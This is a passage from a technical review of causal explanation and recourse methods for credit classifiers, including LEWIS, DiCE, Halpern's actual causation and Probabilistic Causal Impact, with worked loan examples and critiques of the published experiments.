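Mothilal and colleagues derive their counts from two probabilities in Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causation. In the simpler version, among cases with a given feature value and decision, $\alpha$ is the share in which changing that value alone would change the decision. The second probability, $\beta$, is how likely the decision is when we set the feature to that value and let everything else vary. One of their examples is a model with three yes-or-no features, worth 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, that gives a positive output if the total is at least 0.5. If all combinations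 are equally common, the 0.4 feature has an $\alpha$ of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.75, and each 0.1 feature has 0.5 for both. An ideal explanation would have 1 for both, but no single feature in this model does, and Mothilal and colleagues expect such explanations to be rare in practice.

They argue that minimal-change counterfactuals reflect $\alpha$ while LIME and SHAP reflect $\beta$, which fits the result about SHAP's value function. A user who wants both would then need both kinds of tool. But their sufficiency count is a poor estimate of $\beta$. For high savings at the second lender, for example, $\beta$ is 0.60 and the count is 0.

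### Sets that are both sufficient and necessary

A set of features can be enough to produce a decision and still leave out something important. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) therefore proposes searching for sets that are both sufficient and necessary. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output for a case $x$, and let $f_\emptyset$ be its average output. For a set of features $S$, let $f_S(x)$ be the average output when the features in $S$ keep their values and the rest take values from other cases, and let $\bar S$ be the features outside $S$. The set $S$ is sufficient if keeping its values keeps the average output $f_S(x)$ close to $f(x)$. It is necessary if replacing its values, while keeping those in $\bar S$, brings the average output $f_{\bar S}(x)$ close to $f_\emptyset$.

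For the applicant with low savings and a bad history, the output is 0 and the average is 0.33. Low savings alone are perfectly sufficient. But if we remove them, the bad history keeps the output at 0, so they aren't necessary. The same is true of the bad history, and only the two together are both sufficient and necessary.

To find such sets, the method limits the size of $S$ and minimises

$$\alpha\,|f(x) - f_S(x)| + (1-\alpha)\,|f_{\bar S}(x) - f_\emptyset|.$$

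The user chooses $\alpha$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ of Mothilal and colleagues), and raising it from 0 to 1 shifts the emphasis from necessity to sufficiency. If the minimum is $\epsilon$, the set falls short of perfect sufficiency by at most $\epsilon/\alpha$ and of perfect necessity by at most $\epsilon/(1-\alpha)$, because neither term can exceed the total.

The paper also proves that a sufficient set and a necessary set must overlap if the sufficient set stays sufficient whatever features we add to it, and the tolerance for "close" is less than half the distance between $f(x)$ and the average. If the two sets had no features in common, removing the necessary set would leave the whole sufficient set in place. The output would then have to be close to both $f(x)$ and the average, which is impossible with that tolerance. If the necessary set also stays necessary whatever features we add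 to it, some set is both sufficient and necessary and has fewer features than the two sets' sizes added together.

"Necessary" has an unusual meaning here, because returning to the average needn't reverse the decision. The average applicant has a 33% chance of a loan, so the applicant in the example would probably still be refused. The definition can also include features that had no part in the decision. If an applicant has low savings and a good credit history, removing the low savings leaves a 55% chance of a loan. This is well above the average, so with a strict tolerance the necessary set must also include the good history. It would be odd to tell this applicant that a good credit history was part of the reason for the refusal.

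### Responsibility and causal explanations

The responsibility score that Bertossi describes depends only on how many other entries have to change before an entry becomes decisive. It requires no causal model and no assumptions about how common the values are, so it doesn't distinguish a change that most applicants could make in a month from one that nobody could make.

The formula is also a convention. Urbaniak and colleagues recall that Salimi (later a co-creator of LEWIS) and colleagues applied it to database queries in 2016, found the rankings unintuitive, and replaced it with a measure of causal effect.

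Sander Beckers (2022) stays closer to logic but uses a causal model. As Urbaniak and colleagues describe his account, an explanation can hold some variables at their actual values and specify a network of variables to protect from outside interference. Suppose someone's savings depend on having a stable job. A stable job and a good history together guarantee this person a loan only if nothing else interferes with the savings. Protecting savings makes that condition explicit, which helps anyone who wants to act on the explanation. Beckers's account has no probabilities. An explanation is good if and only if no better one dominates it.

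These definitions differ from LEWIS in what they change, what they keep fixed and what the user has to supply:

| Definition | What changes | What stays fixed | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEWIS | One attribute and whatever it affects | The person's background factors | Records, a causal diagram and monotonicity |
| LENS | Everything outside the factor | The factor | Cases to sample and a threshold |
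| Counterfactual counts | One feature, or all the others | The remaining features | A program that generates examples |
| Unified sets | The features outside the set, then those inside it | The remaining features | Cases to sample and a weight |
| Responsibility | As few other entries as possible, then the entry itself | The remaining entries | Only the classifier |
| Beckers's explanations | The candidate causes and whatever they affect | Chosen variables, at their actual values | The causal equations |

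### The credit check that never happened

The Old Boys' Club Bank shows why it can matter to hold intermediate steps fixed. In the strict version of the example, the bank checks credit only for men and rejects every woman. It makes the same decisions as a bank that checks everyone's credit and then approves only men who pass, so any score based on forms and decisions alone is the same for both banks. Responsibility, for instance, is 1/2 each for Alice's gender and her bad credit at both banks, even though the Old Boys' Club Bank never checked her credit.

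Philosophers call this preemption: Alice's gender led to the refusal before her credit could. Halpern's theory deals with it by holding certain facts, called witnesses, at their actual values. In the version that Urbaniak and colleagues use, an attribute value is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

- The value and the outcome both actually occurred.
- For some choice of witnesses, changing the value would change the outcome.
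- If the candidate consists of several values, no smaller part of it would do.

Alice did not fail a credit check. If we hold that fact fixed and make her a man, the bank approves the loan, so her gender is a cause of the refusal. If we improve her credit instead, the bank still refuses the loan under every choice of witnesses because she is a woman, so her credit is not a cause.

Halpern's test gives only a yes-or-no answer, and it may require trying every possible set of witnesses. It also treats far-fetched causes like ordinary ones. Urbaniak and colleagues imagine someone who drops a lit match next to a fuel pump, and someone else whose match sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which then runs to the petrol station. Both people cause a fire, but the second seems less responsible.

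Their method, Probabilistic Causal Impact, takes a weighted average over many sets of witnesses instead of searching for one suitable set. Each draw randomly selects the background factors, a set of attributes to change and a set of witnesses to hold fixed. The method then runs the causal model once with the actual attribute values and once with alternative ones. For a yes-or-no outcome, a draw counts towards an attribute's score if the attribute was in the set to change, the actual values reproduce the decision, and the alternatives reverse it.

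In the noisier version of the bank, which checks 20% of women and 90% of men, Pearl's necessity is 0.045 for Alice's gender and 0.18 for her credit. The bank's equations give the following probabilities that Alice would have got the loan:

| What changes | Check result recalculated | Check result held at its actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 4.5% | 71% |
| Credit | 18% | 0% |
| Both | 90% | 71% |

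The middle column contains Pearl's two scores. When we change Alice's gender to male and recalculate everything, the bank usually checks the man's credit and rejects him because of his credit, so her gender appears to matter very little.

The right-hand column removes this second obstacle. In 70% of cases, the bank would not check Alice as a woman but would check her as a man. She has not failed a check, and we hold that fixed, so the man gets the loan. In another 20% of cases, the bank checked Alice and she failed. We hold her failure fixed too, and a man who fails has a 5% chance of a loan, which adds 1 percentage point. In the last 10%, the bank would not check her either way. Changing her credit now has no effect, because credit influences the decision only through the result of the check.

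Urbaniak and colleagues give equal weight to the three rows and to the two columns. The "both" row contributes equally to gender and credit, so the order depends on the other two rows. In those rows, gender has 4.5% and 71%, and credit has 18% and 0%. The published scores are 0.263 for gender and 0.199 for credit, the reverse of Pearl's order. Both scores include a factor of two thirds that doesn't follow from the paper's definition. Without it, they would be 0.394 and 0.298, which leaves the order unchanged.

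### What the reversal depends on

Most weightings put gender ahead. The right-hand column only has to get more than about 16% of the weight.

The choice of witness matters much more. The calculation holds fixed whether Alice *failed* a check, not whether she *had* one, and this makes a difference because the noisy bank refuses everyone it doesn't check. If we instead hold fixed whether a check took place, changing Alice's gender gets her a loan only 1% of the time and changing her credit does so 18% of the time, so credit again ranks above gender. The method provides no way to decide which fact to hold fixed. Urbaniak and colleagues chose the one that agrees with intuition about Alice, and they had already made matching that intuition one of their requirements for a good score.

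The scores are also unreliable for comparing people. The same bank refused Bob, who has bad credit. There is a roughly 90% chance that the bank checked his credit and failed him for it. Yet his credit scores 0.119, less than the 0.199 for Alice's credit, which the bank probably never saw. Bob's score is low because it holds the result of his check fixed, which blocks the route by which his credit led to the refusal. Pearl's necessity ranks the two correctly, with 0.90 for Bob's credit and 0.18 for Alice's.

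Pearl's scores are also the better guide for Alice. Good credit would have given her an 18% chance of a loan. The 71% describes a man with bad credit who takes a credit check and doesn't fail it, so it isn't a forecast of any real outcome. It does isolate the part of the refusal that came from the bank's rule about women, which would interest a court deciding whether the bank had discriminated against her.

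The main drawback of Probabilistic Causal Impact is that it needs a full causal model, including every equation and the probabilities of all the background factors. LEWIS can estimate its scores from a causal diagram and records if its assumptions hold. Because different equations can fit the same records equally well, Urbaniak and colleagues average over the models that remain plausible given the data. They acknowledge that obtaining a reliable range of such models is a separate, difficult problem. The user also has to choose the attributes to test, the possible witnesses, the weights, the alternative values and the rule for scoring each draw. They recommend checking whether the ranking stays the same under different limits on how many attributes can change together.

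An outsider usually can't supply all this. Urbaniak and colleagues say their method can be applied to a black-box predictor, but only by giving up some of the causal sensitivity that motivates it.

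## Changes that would reverse a decision

A refused applicant often cares more about what to change than about which entry led to the refusal. One popular answer is a minimal-change counterfactual, the version of the application closest to the original that the classifier would approve. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed these as a way to explain automated decisions under European data protection law without describing a model's internal logic.

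Their method looks for an altered input $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x').$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $f$ is the model's score, $y'$ is the desired score, and $d$ measures distance. The first term penalises missing the desired score, and the second penalises moving away from $x$. In practice, the program raises $\lambda$ until the score is close enough to $y'$.

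Which changes are smallest depends heavily on how we measure distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, then looked for the smallest changes that would produce an average prediction. With an unscaled squared distance, one student would have needed a grade-point average of 8.4, far outside the normal range. They recommend dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies and adding up the results, which tends to give explanations that change only a few features. With this distance, the same student needed only a higher exam score, 34.9 instead of 18.3.

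For both black students in the sample, the closest counterfactual also changed their race to white, which revealed that the predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged isn't evidence that race was irrelevant, since it describes only one way to change the score.

Minimal-change counterfactuals need no causal diagram or monotonicity assumption. They also give a definite answer, which anyone with access to the classifier can check by entering the altered form. But the answer holds only if everything else on the form stays the same.

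Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* that some condition of this kind is unavoidable. No method can always give an answer that contains only new values and guarantees a different decision for everyone who has them. For example, an applicant to the second lender with low savings and a good credit history needs only high savings to get a loan. High savings don't guarantee a loan for everyone, because people with a bad history still get refused. Adding "and a good history" would guarantee one, but this applicant already has a good history, so it isn't a change. According to Amgoud and Cooper, nearly all existing methods give a weaker answer, which changes the decision in the particular case but not necessarily for everyone with the new values.

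### Several answers instead of one

The closest approved form may require something the applicant can't change. DiCE, a system that Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced, therefore returns several different forms, $c_1, \dots, c_k$. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\text{loss}(f(c_i), y') + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_i d(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det(K), \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + d(c_i, c_j)}.$$

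The loss is zero once a form is safely past the decision boundary, so DiCE can't lower it by suggesting larger changes than necessary. The determinant rewards variety among the forms. For two forms a distance $d$ apart, it equals $1 - 1/(1+d)^2$, which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

On four datasets, nearly all of DiCE's forms received the desired decision, even when the researchers requested ten per person. Because DiCE also aimed for variety, its forms were further from the original than those of methods that only minimised distance. DiCE also requires the model's gradient (how its output responds to tiny changes in its inputs), which the owner of a true black box might not reveal.

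Some of DiCE's alternatives are unrealistic. A classifier trained on census data predicted that a 22-year-old single woman with a high-school education earned no more than $50,000. In one alternative, she has finished professional school, works 57 hours a week and is married, but is still 22. In the same dataset, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan found that more than a third of the alternatives that changed a person's education were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without raising the person's age. DiCE can filter out such alternatives afterwards, but only if the user supplies the rule they break.

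### When one change leads to another

These failures occur because the search changes only the entries on a form, while an applicant has to change the circumstances those entries describe. Suppose a lender approves applications with at least 60 points, giving one point for every $1,000 of salary, one for every $1,000 of savings, and five for every year with the current employer. An applicant with a salary of $30,000, savings of $5,000 and three years with the current employer has 50 points, and one of the nearest approved forms differs only in having a salary of $40,000.

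This advice could be too demanding. If the applicant saves a quarter of any raise, a promotion to $38,000 is enough, because savings rise to $7,000 and the total reaches 60. The advice could also backfire. If the only way to earn $40,000 is to join a new employer, the applicant loses 15 points for length of service and ends up with 47.5, fewer than before.

Wachter and colleagues knew that their method treats features as independent and defended this choice. People can use counterfactuals to check their data for errors, and correcting a mistyped salary doesn't change anyone's savings. They also argued that an accurate causal model is hard to build and hard to explain to the public. This is a good defence when an applicant wants to contest a decision. But Wachter and colleagues also wanted to help people change their future behaviour, and the lost 15 points matter for that purpose.

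### How LEWIS searches for an action

LEWIS searches for actions instead of altered forms. The user lists the attributes that the applicant could change, assigns a cost to each change, and chooses a threshold $\alpha$, such as 0.9. LEWIS then looks for the cheapest action whose sufficiency score is at least $\alpha$. If $a$ stands for the current values of those attributes and $\hat a$ for the new ones, the problem is

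$$\min_{\hat a}\; \text{Cost}(a, \hat a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Sufficiency}(\hat a) \ge \alpha.$$

The total cost is the sum of the costs of the separate changes. This assumes that making two changes together is neither easier nor harder than making them separately, and that someone knows what each change would cost this applicant.

The next step is to express the constraint in terms of probabilities that records can supply. LEWIS restricts the context $k$ to attributes that the action can't affect, and assumes that holding these fixed removes all confounding. The constraint then becomes

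$$\Pr(o \mid \hat a, k) \;\ge\; \Pr(o \mid a, k) + \alpha \Pr(o' \mid a, k).$$

For example, if the lender approves 20% of similar applicants with the current values, the new values must have an approval rate of at least 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 92%. Under monotonicity, this is equivalent to requiring a sufficiency of 0.9. If monotonicity fails, the formula gives only a lower limit on sufficiency, so values that meet the constraint still have a sufficiency of at least 0.9. An error in the causal diagram is more dangerous, because applicants who chose a longer repayment period, for example, might have a high approval rate for some other reason.

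LEWIS estimates the approval rate for each possible action with a logistic model, which makes the constraint linear. The model assumes that each change adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of approval, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. An approval rate of 20% has log-odds of −1.39, and 92% has log-odds of 2.44, so the changes have to add at least 3.83. Suppose these are the options:

| Change | Added log-odds | Cost |
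|---|---|---|
| Longer repayment period | 1.5 | 1 |
| Medium savings | 1.2 | 1 |
| High savings | 2.5 | 2 |
| Different loan purpose | 0.8 | 1 |

The last step is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each option gets a variable that is 1 if the plan includes it and 0 if not, and the plan can include at most one new value per attribute. No single change would be enough here. The lowest-cost solution combines a longer repayment period with high savings, which adds 4.0 at a cost of 3.

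Fixed contributions can describe a classifier poorly. At the third lender, where employment decides whether savings or credit history counts, a self-employed applicant with high savings and a bad history could get a loan by becoming an employee. But the average effect of employment is 0, so a logistic model without interactions gives it no weight. If the applicant can't repair the credit history, the program will find no solution even though one exists.

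The program also misses some indirect influence. In Galhotra and colleagues' formulation, an action sets every attribute on the user's list, including those that keep their current values. If the list contains both job and savings, a plan that changes only the job holds savings fixed, so the extra savings that a better job would bring don't count. Minimal-change methods make the same mistake, although LEWIS avoids it for attributes that are not on the list.

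### Tests of the search

Galhotra and colleagues tested the search on synthetic applicants, generated from equations that follow the causal diagram for the German credit data. They sampled 1,000 refused applicants, set the sufficiency threshold at 0.9, and counted every unit of change equally. Because they knew the equations, they could calculate the true sufficiency of every recommendation. All 1,000 exceeded 0.9 with the smallest possible total change. This is good evidence that the approximations can work when LEWIS has the right diagram and plenty of data. The synthetic dataset had only six attributes and ten times as many rows as the real German data, so the test was much easier.

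The LEWIS paper also reports running times on a causal diagram with 100 variables. As the number of actionable variables rose from 5 to 100, the number of constraints rose from 6 to 101 and the running time from 1.65 to 8.35 seconds. Checking every action would be impossible, because even with two values per variable, 100 variables have about $10^{30}$ combinations. The paper does not report how often the recommended actions would have worked for the larger problems.

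On real data, the paper compares LEWIS's recommendations with those of LinearIP for only one applicant, Maeve. LinearIP also uses integer programming, but it depends on a linear classifier and ignores causal relationships between attributes. The two methods recommended the same action at low thresholds, but LinearIP found no solution above 0.8. One case can't show how often such a difference occurs or which feature of LEWIS is responsible. It also can't show that LEWIS's advice was right, because returning nothing is correct if no available action has an 80% chance of success.

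Galhotra and colleagues also considered a competing causal method, but left it out because it can't handle actions on categorical attributes such as loan purpose. They didn't attempt recourse for COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, because its attributes describe past crimes that nobody can undo.

### Recourse without the equations

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) presented the competing causal approach in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*. They proved that without knowing the true equations, one cannot in general guarantee that an action that affects other attributes will work, however much data one has.

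The proof uses two models with three attributes and a hidden number that is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $K$. When the first two attributes are equal, the third is the hidden number in the first model and $K$ minus the hidden number in the second. Both rules make every value from 0 to $K$ equally likely, so no one can use records or experiments to tell the models apart. In both models, a person with the values 1, 0 and 0 must have a hidden number of 0. If this person changes the first attribute to 0, the third stays at 0 in the first model but becomes $K$ in the second. A lender that requires a high third value would therefore approve the person only in the second model.

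Karimi and colleagues therefore aim for a high probability of success, and offer two methods that require only the causal diagram and data. The first assumes that each attribute is a function of its causes plus a personal surplus or shortfall. If people who earn $30,000 typically have $3,000 in savings, an applicant with $5,000 has a surplus of $2,000 and would keep it after a raise. The function itself is uncertain, so the method averages over many functions that fit the data. Where $h$ is the classifier's output after the action, it requires

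$$\mathbb{E}[h] \ge 0.5 + \gamma\sqrt{\text{Var}[h]}.$$

A larger $\gamma$ requires a wider safety margin when the prediction is uncertain. With $\gamma = 0$, an action needs only about an even chance of success, much less than LEWIS's threshold of 0.9.

The second method drops the assumption about personal surpluses and estimates the average effect of the action on people similar to the applicant. This is closer to LEWIS, which also pools similar people but takes into account that the lender refused this applicant. In experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic loan data, methods that relied on a single best guess of the equations often recommended actions that failed or required larger changes than necessary. The second method worked better when the assumption about surpluses was false.

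### More than one possible diagram

LEWIS and the methods of Karimi and colleagues assume the causal diagram is known, but several diagrams can fit the same data. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) describes a mortgage applicant whose data fit two diagrams, one in which savings reduce debt and one in which debt prevents saving. The action that takes the least effort under each diagram fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under both diagrams.

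Their first algorithm looks for the action that takes the least effort and works under every candidate diagram. Such an action may not exist. For example, if the applicant can change only savings and the lender looks only at debt, no action works under the diagram where debt affects savings, because changing savings there leaves debt the same. The second algorithm therefore accepts actions that work under a chosen share of the diagrams. In a deliberately difficult example with 20 diagrams, it found an action for all 100 applicants when the required share was 60%, for 95 when it was 80%, and for 38 when it was 90%.

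Relaxing the requirement can do more harm than good. In a simulation with 1,000 applicants and 20 attributes, it raised the number who received a recommendation from 341 to 436 but lowered the number whose recommendation worked from 251 to 184, so the success rate fell from 74% to 42%. At least 67 people must have lost a recommendation that would have worked, probably because the relaxed search found them an easier change. Even under the strict requirement, about a quarter of the recommendations failed, so agreement among the diagrams didn't remove the uncertainty about the equations.

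### Changing the prediction but not the outcome

All of these methods aim to change the classifier's decision, but an action can change what the classifier predicts, such as whether an applicant will repay, without changing the actual outcome. One example from Wachter and colleagues gives the insulin reading a woman would need for a diabetes model to assign her a risk score of 0.51. A drug that altered the reading would alter the score whether or not it made her healthier.

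A correct causal diagram doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a lender's classifier did use the gold card box, because cardholders tend to repay. Getting a card would then cause an approval, so it would have a high sufficiency score, and LEWIS would recommend it if it were easy to get. But the card wouldn't make the applicant any more able to repay. If many people followed this advice, cardholders would stop being unusually reliable, and the lender would have a reason to retrain the classifier. The advice would then stop working, because it depends on the classifier staying roughly the same. Galhotra and colleagues leave protection against such gaming to future work.

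This objection doesn't apply when the applicant only wants to know how the classifier works, or when its prediction is wrong. Someone who would have repaid anyway loses nothing by getting a gold card in order to be approved. For everyone else, one could add a second constraint that the action must also make repayment more likely. This would require a diagram that includes repayment, as well as data on who repaid, which lenders have only for the people they approved.

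## Simulations with known answers

With real data, nobody can check the necessity score of a stable job, because nobody can observe what an applicant's savings would have been without the job. In a simulation, the researcher can rerun the equations for each applicant without the job and count the decisions that change. For the second lender, this gives a true score of 0.625. The researcher then gives the method only the ordinary records and compares its estimate with the true score.

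### LEWIS on synthetic credit data

Galhotra and colleagues ran this kind of test on German-syn, the synthetic credit data they also used to test recourse. It has 10,000 applicants with six attributes each. The black box is a random forest that predicts a credit score between 0 and 1, and 0.5 or more counts as favourable. They calculated the true necessity and sufficiency scores from the equations with Pearl's three steps, while LEWIS estimated them from the diagram and the forest's predictions.

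The LEWIS paper describes the estimates as "consistently similar" to the true scores. Some agreement was expected, because the paper proves that the formulas are correct when the causal diagram is right and monotonicity holds. The test adds evidence that the regression LEWIS uses to estimate probabilities doesn't distort the scores much.

This comparison covers only global scores, which are computed over the whole population. Local scores would have been a harder test because their context can include effects of the attribute, and the formula then leaves out the attribute's indirect influence. German-syn's equations would have made it possible to calculate the resulting errors.

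Galhotra and colleagues also estimated the joint score for account status at different sample sizes. With more applicants, the estimates varied less and converged on the true score. Among the second lender's applicants with good credit histories, for example, the true joint score for a stable job is 0.50. An estimate from 10,000 such applicants, half of them with stable jobs, would typically be off by about 0.009. With 1,000, the size of the real German dataset, it would be off by about 0.03, and with 100 by about 0.09. So a score for a small group can be badly wrong even if every assumption holds.

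### Why SHAP gave age and sex almost nothing

In German-syn, age and sex affect the prediction only through account status and savings. SHAP and permutation importance both gave age and sex scores close to 0, while LEWIS detected their indirect influence. Galhotra and colleagues say the other two methods missed it because they capture correlation.

That explanation doesn't fit the result. Age and sex affect status and savings, which affect the prediction, so we would expect both to correlate with it. A method that measured correlation should have given them some credit. Scores near 0 make more sense if both methods measure how the forest uses its inputs, as marginal Shapley values do.

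The near-zero scores are therefore correct about the forest but wrong about the applicants. The equations and the forest together determine the answers to both questions, so German-syn could have tested methods on either. Galhotra and colleagues chose total causal influence as the standard, which a method that ignores the diagram was unlikely to meet. A comparison with causal Shapley values, which also use a diagram, would have been more informative.

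### Breaking monotonicity on purpose

For a second test, Galhotra and colleagues rewrote the equations so that getting older sometimes helped an applicant and sometimes did harm. They trained a random forest and XGBoost (another method that combines decision trees) on the new data, and measured the violation of monotonicity as

$$\Lambda = \Pr(o'_{X \leftarrow x} \mid o,\, x').$$

Under monotonicity, no one approved with the less favourable value would have been refused with the more favourable one. As long as this failed for less than 25% of the people approved with the less favourable value, LEWIS's scores differed from the true ones by less than 5%, and the attributes kept their correct order.

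This is reassuring about mild violations, but 0.25 isn't a safe limit in general. Suppose nothing confounds the comparison, and let $p$ and $q$ be the approval rates with the more and the less favourable value. The difference $p - q$ equals the share of people the favourable value helps minus the share it harms, and the share it harms is $q\Lambda$. So

$$\text{True joint score} = (p - q) + q\Lambda,$$

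while LEWIS reports only $p - q$. The size of the error depends on $q$ as well as $\Lambda$. For the applicants with good credit histories, $p$ is 0.8 and $q$ is 0.3. If $\Lambda$ were 0.25, the true joint score would be 0.575 and LEWIS would still report 0.50, which is 13% too low. With a $q$ of 0.1, the error would be only 0.025.

An analyst also cannot look up $\Lambda$ for a real lender, because it is itself a counterfactual probability. The unchanged ranking is encouraging, but German-syn has only six attributes. With 20 or more, some scores would probably be close enough for errors of this size to change their order.

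### Checking a score against a theory

The true scores in German-syn follow from the definitions and the equations. Probabilistic Causal Impact, the method that averages over many choices of which facts to hold fixed, is harder to test because its scores depend on weights the user chooses. Urbaniak and colleagues instead compare it with the results of Halpern's theory of actual causation.

The synthetic model combines several patterns: a cause that is both necessary and sufficient, causes that overdetermine the outcome, a cause that preempts another, and a variable with no effect. Ten checks on two contrasting cases tested, for example, whether the active cause scores higher than the preempted one and whether the irrelevant variable's score stays near 0. The method passed all ten, but a difference only had to be larger than random sampling would produce, so it could still be small.

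Urbaniak and colleagues also prove that, under suitable conditions, a candidate has a positive score exactly when it is an actual cause. The ten passes are therefore stronger evidence that the program does what its designers intended than that the scores measure responsibility well, since someone who rejects Halpern's verdicts has no reason to count agreement with them in the scores' favor.

The scaling experiment compares the method with an exact search for causes under Halpern's definition. With a limit of one hour, exact search reached its maximum at about 17 variables. Each variable can be changed, held fixed or left alone, so 17 variables give $3^{17}$ combinations, or about 129 million. Random sampling, using only the necessity half of the method, handled roughly 73 to 145 variables. It attributed the outcome correctly at least 85% of the time for up to 89 variables according to one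 passage of the paper, and for up to about 60 according to another.

The test problems also suited sampling. If holding a few facts fixed reveals a cause in these problems, holding more facts fixed reveals it too, so the program can safely try only small sets. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that when only a rare combination reveals the cause, sampling can take as much computation as trying every combination.

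### A cause and its mediator

In another experiment, a signal affects an outcome only through a mediator, and each step adds random noise. In the case to be explained, all three variables equal 1, compared with an average of 0.5. The score for a cause is the average distance between the outcome and 1 when the cause takes other values, minus the average distance when the cause keeps its value and only the noise varies.

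| Facts held fixed | Mediator's score | Signal's score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.283 | 0.249 | 0.034 |
| Sometimes the third variable | 0.319 | 0.186 | 0.133 |

The signal scores lower than the mediator because two sources of noise, rather than one, separate it from the outcome. Ordinary and causal Shapley values are 0.25 for both variables. Urbaniak and colleagues say holding facts fixed makes the ordering robust, because small changes in the noise could otherwise reverse it.

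The larger margin in the second row means less than its size suggests, because most of it comes from draws in which the method holds the mediator fixed while scoring the signal. Holding the mediator fixed blocks the signal's only route, so these draws contribute nothing to the signal's score. The method also sometimes holds the signal fixed when it scores the mediator, but the mediator's score rises because the method changes the mediator in three quarters of its draws instead of two thirds. The average contribution per draw is 0.425 in both rows.

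There is also no true margin to compare these figures with. Urbaniak and colleagues call ranking the direct cause first a convention and accept that the opposite ranking would be equally principled. The experiment shows that their method can distinguish a direct cause from an indirect one, which the Shapley values failed to do here.

They then set all three variables to their average of 0.5. Both kinds of Shapley value fell to 0 because the prediction no longer differed from the average, so there was no difference to divide up. With nothing held fixed, Probabilistic Causal Impact still gave the mediator 0.189 and the signal 0.154. Which result is more useful depends on the foil. There is nothing to explain if the foil is the average outcome, but the signal and the mediator still explain why the outcome was 0.5 rather than another value.

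A third variation reverses the task by predicting the signal from the mediator and the outcome. Ordinary Shapley values gave the outcome 0.139, although it has no effect on the signal. Causal Shapley values correctly gave the outcome 0 but gave the mediator 0.357, although the mediator doesn't affect the signal either. Urbaniak and colleagues count these as errors. They are errors about the world, but the prediction model uses the mediator as an input, so 0.357 can still be a reasonable description of the model. The same ambiguity arises with age and sex in German-syn.

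### The unreliable poison

Urbaniak and colleagues also use a puzzle from the philosophy of causation, in which one enemy poisons a desert traveller's canteen and another shoots it, draining the water. If the evidence shows that the traveller drank first and died of the poison, the poisoner gets a score of 1/3. In a second version, the dose is fatal only 10% of the time, and the score falls to 5/24, or about 0.21. Urbaniak and colleagues present the lower score as a success, because an unreliable cause seems less responsible than a reliable one.

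The score falls, as expected, but the fall doesn't reflect how reliable the poison was. The second version adds a variable for whether the dose was fatal, and the method may hold this variable fixed too. As they explain, this extra choice halves the weight of the one combination that counts fully against the poisoner. Since the evidence already establishes that the dose was fatal, the calculation never uses the 10%, and a dose that was fatal 99% of the time would give the poisoner the same 5/24.

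### Models with no agreed answer

Even when a simulation's equations are known, there may be no correct answer to compare with. Urbaniak and colleagues simulated an epidemic with two policies, lockdown and masking, and scored how responsible each was for whether the epidemic overshot a threshold. Removing one policy at a time didn't distinguish between them, but Probabilistic Causal Impact gave lockdown about twice as much responsibility. Lockdown also scored higher in 18 of 20 simulated epidemics. The ordering is therefore fairly stable, but no independent calculation confirms the two-to-one ratio.

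Even when the correct ranking of variables is unknown, it shouldn't depend on the units of measurement. The Differential Causal Effect, which scores a variable by how steeply the outcome changes around the variable's actual value, fails this test. In a model of credit limits, its ranking of age and time of application depended on whether time was in hours or minutes, because a slope per hour is 60 times the slope per minute. Probabilistic Causal Impact ranked age first with either unit.

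The largest application is a house-valuation model that a company already uses, with components trained on millions of data points. Probabilistic Causal Impact spread responsibility across variables early in the causal chain, while SHAP assigned most of it to a few near the end. The paper omits the variables' names because of a confidentiality agreement, so readers can't judge which pattern is more plausible. Urbaniak and colleagues rightly claim only that the method can run on a model of this size.

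### Predicting bounds for small groups

Tian and Pearl's bounds, like LEWIS's scores, are hard to estimate for small groups, because the bounds require reliable frequencies for each group. In *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models*, Wang and Li (2025) propose training a model on groups with plenty of data to predict the bounds for the rest.

They simulated a population with 20 yes-or-no features and hid five of them. The other 15 define 32,768 groups. They then generated 50 million experimental results and 50 million ordinary records. That is an average of about 1,500 of each per group, but the features were so uneven that only about 2,050 groups, or 6%, had the 1,300 of each that they required. They trained several kinds of model on these groups and compared the predictions with the true bounds on the joint score, calculated from the equations. These are the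 average errors:

| Model | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.087 | 0.153 |
| Random forest | 0.092 | 0.124 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.105 | 0.140 |
| Transformer | 0.035 | 0.106 |
| Small neural network | 0.023 | 0.025 |

The small network is accurate enough to help find groups in which an action is likely to work. But its predicted bounds, unlike the original ones, aren't guaranteed to contain the true joint score. If the true score is close to the lower bound, overestimating that bound by 0.02 can exclude the score.

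The results also come from a single causal model, in which the same equations apply to every group, so we can learn about rare groups from common ones. But a lender might apply a different rule to a rare group, such as sending its applications to a human reviewer, and data from the common groups would not show this.

The amount of data needed is another obstacle. Wang and Li suggest collecting data directly from about 2,000 chosen groups, and say that about 400 cases per group could give basic accuracy. That would still require about 800,000 experimental results and as many records, although they add that one type of data may sometimes be enough.

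### Wrong diagrams and hidden causes

In German-syn, LEWIS uses the diagram that generated the data. Galhotra and colleagues argue that a diagram needn't be perfect to be useful, but they report no test with a wrong one. Reversing a single arrow can change the scores a lot. Suppose someone wrongly believes that the second lender's applicants get stable jobs because they have savings. LEWIS would treat savings as a confounder and compare only people with the same savings, which gives the job a necessity of 0 instead of 0.625. The lender's records fit both diagrams equally well, so more data wouldn't expose the mistake.

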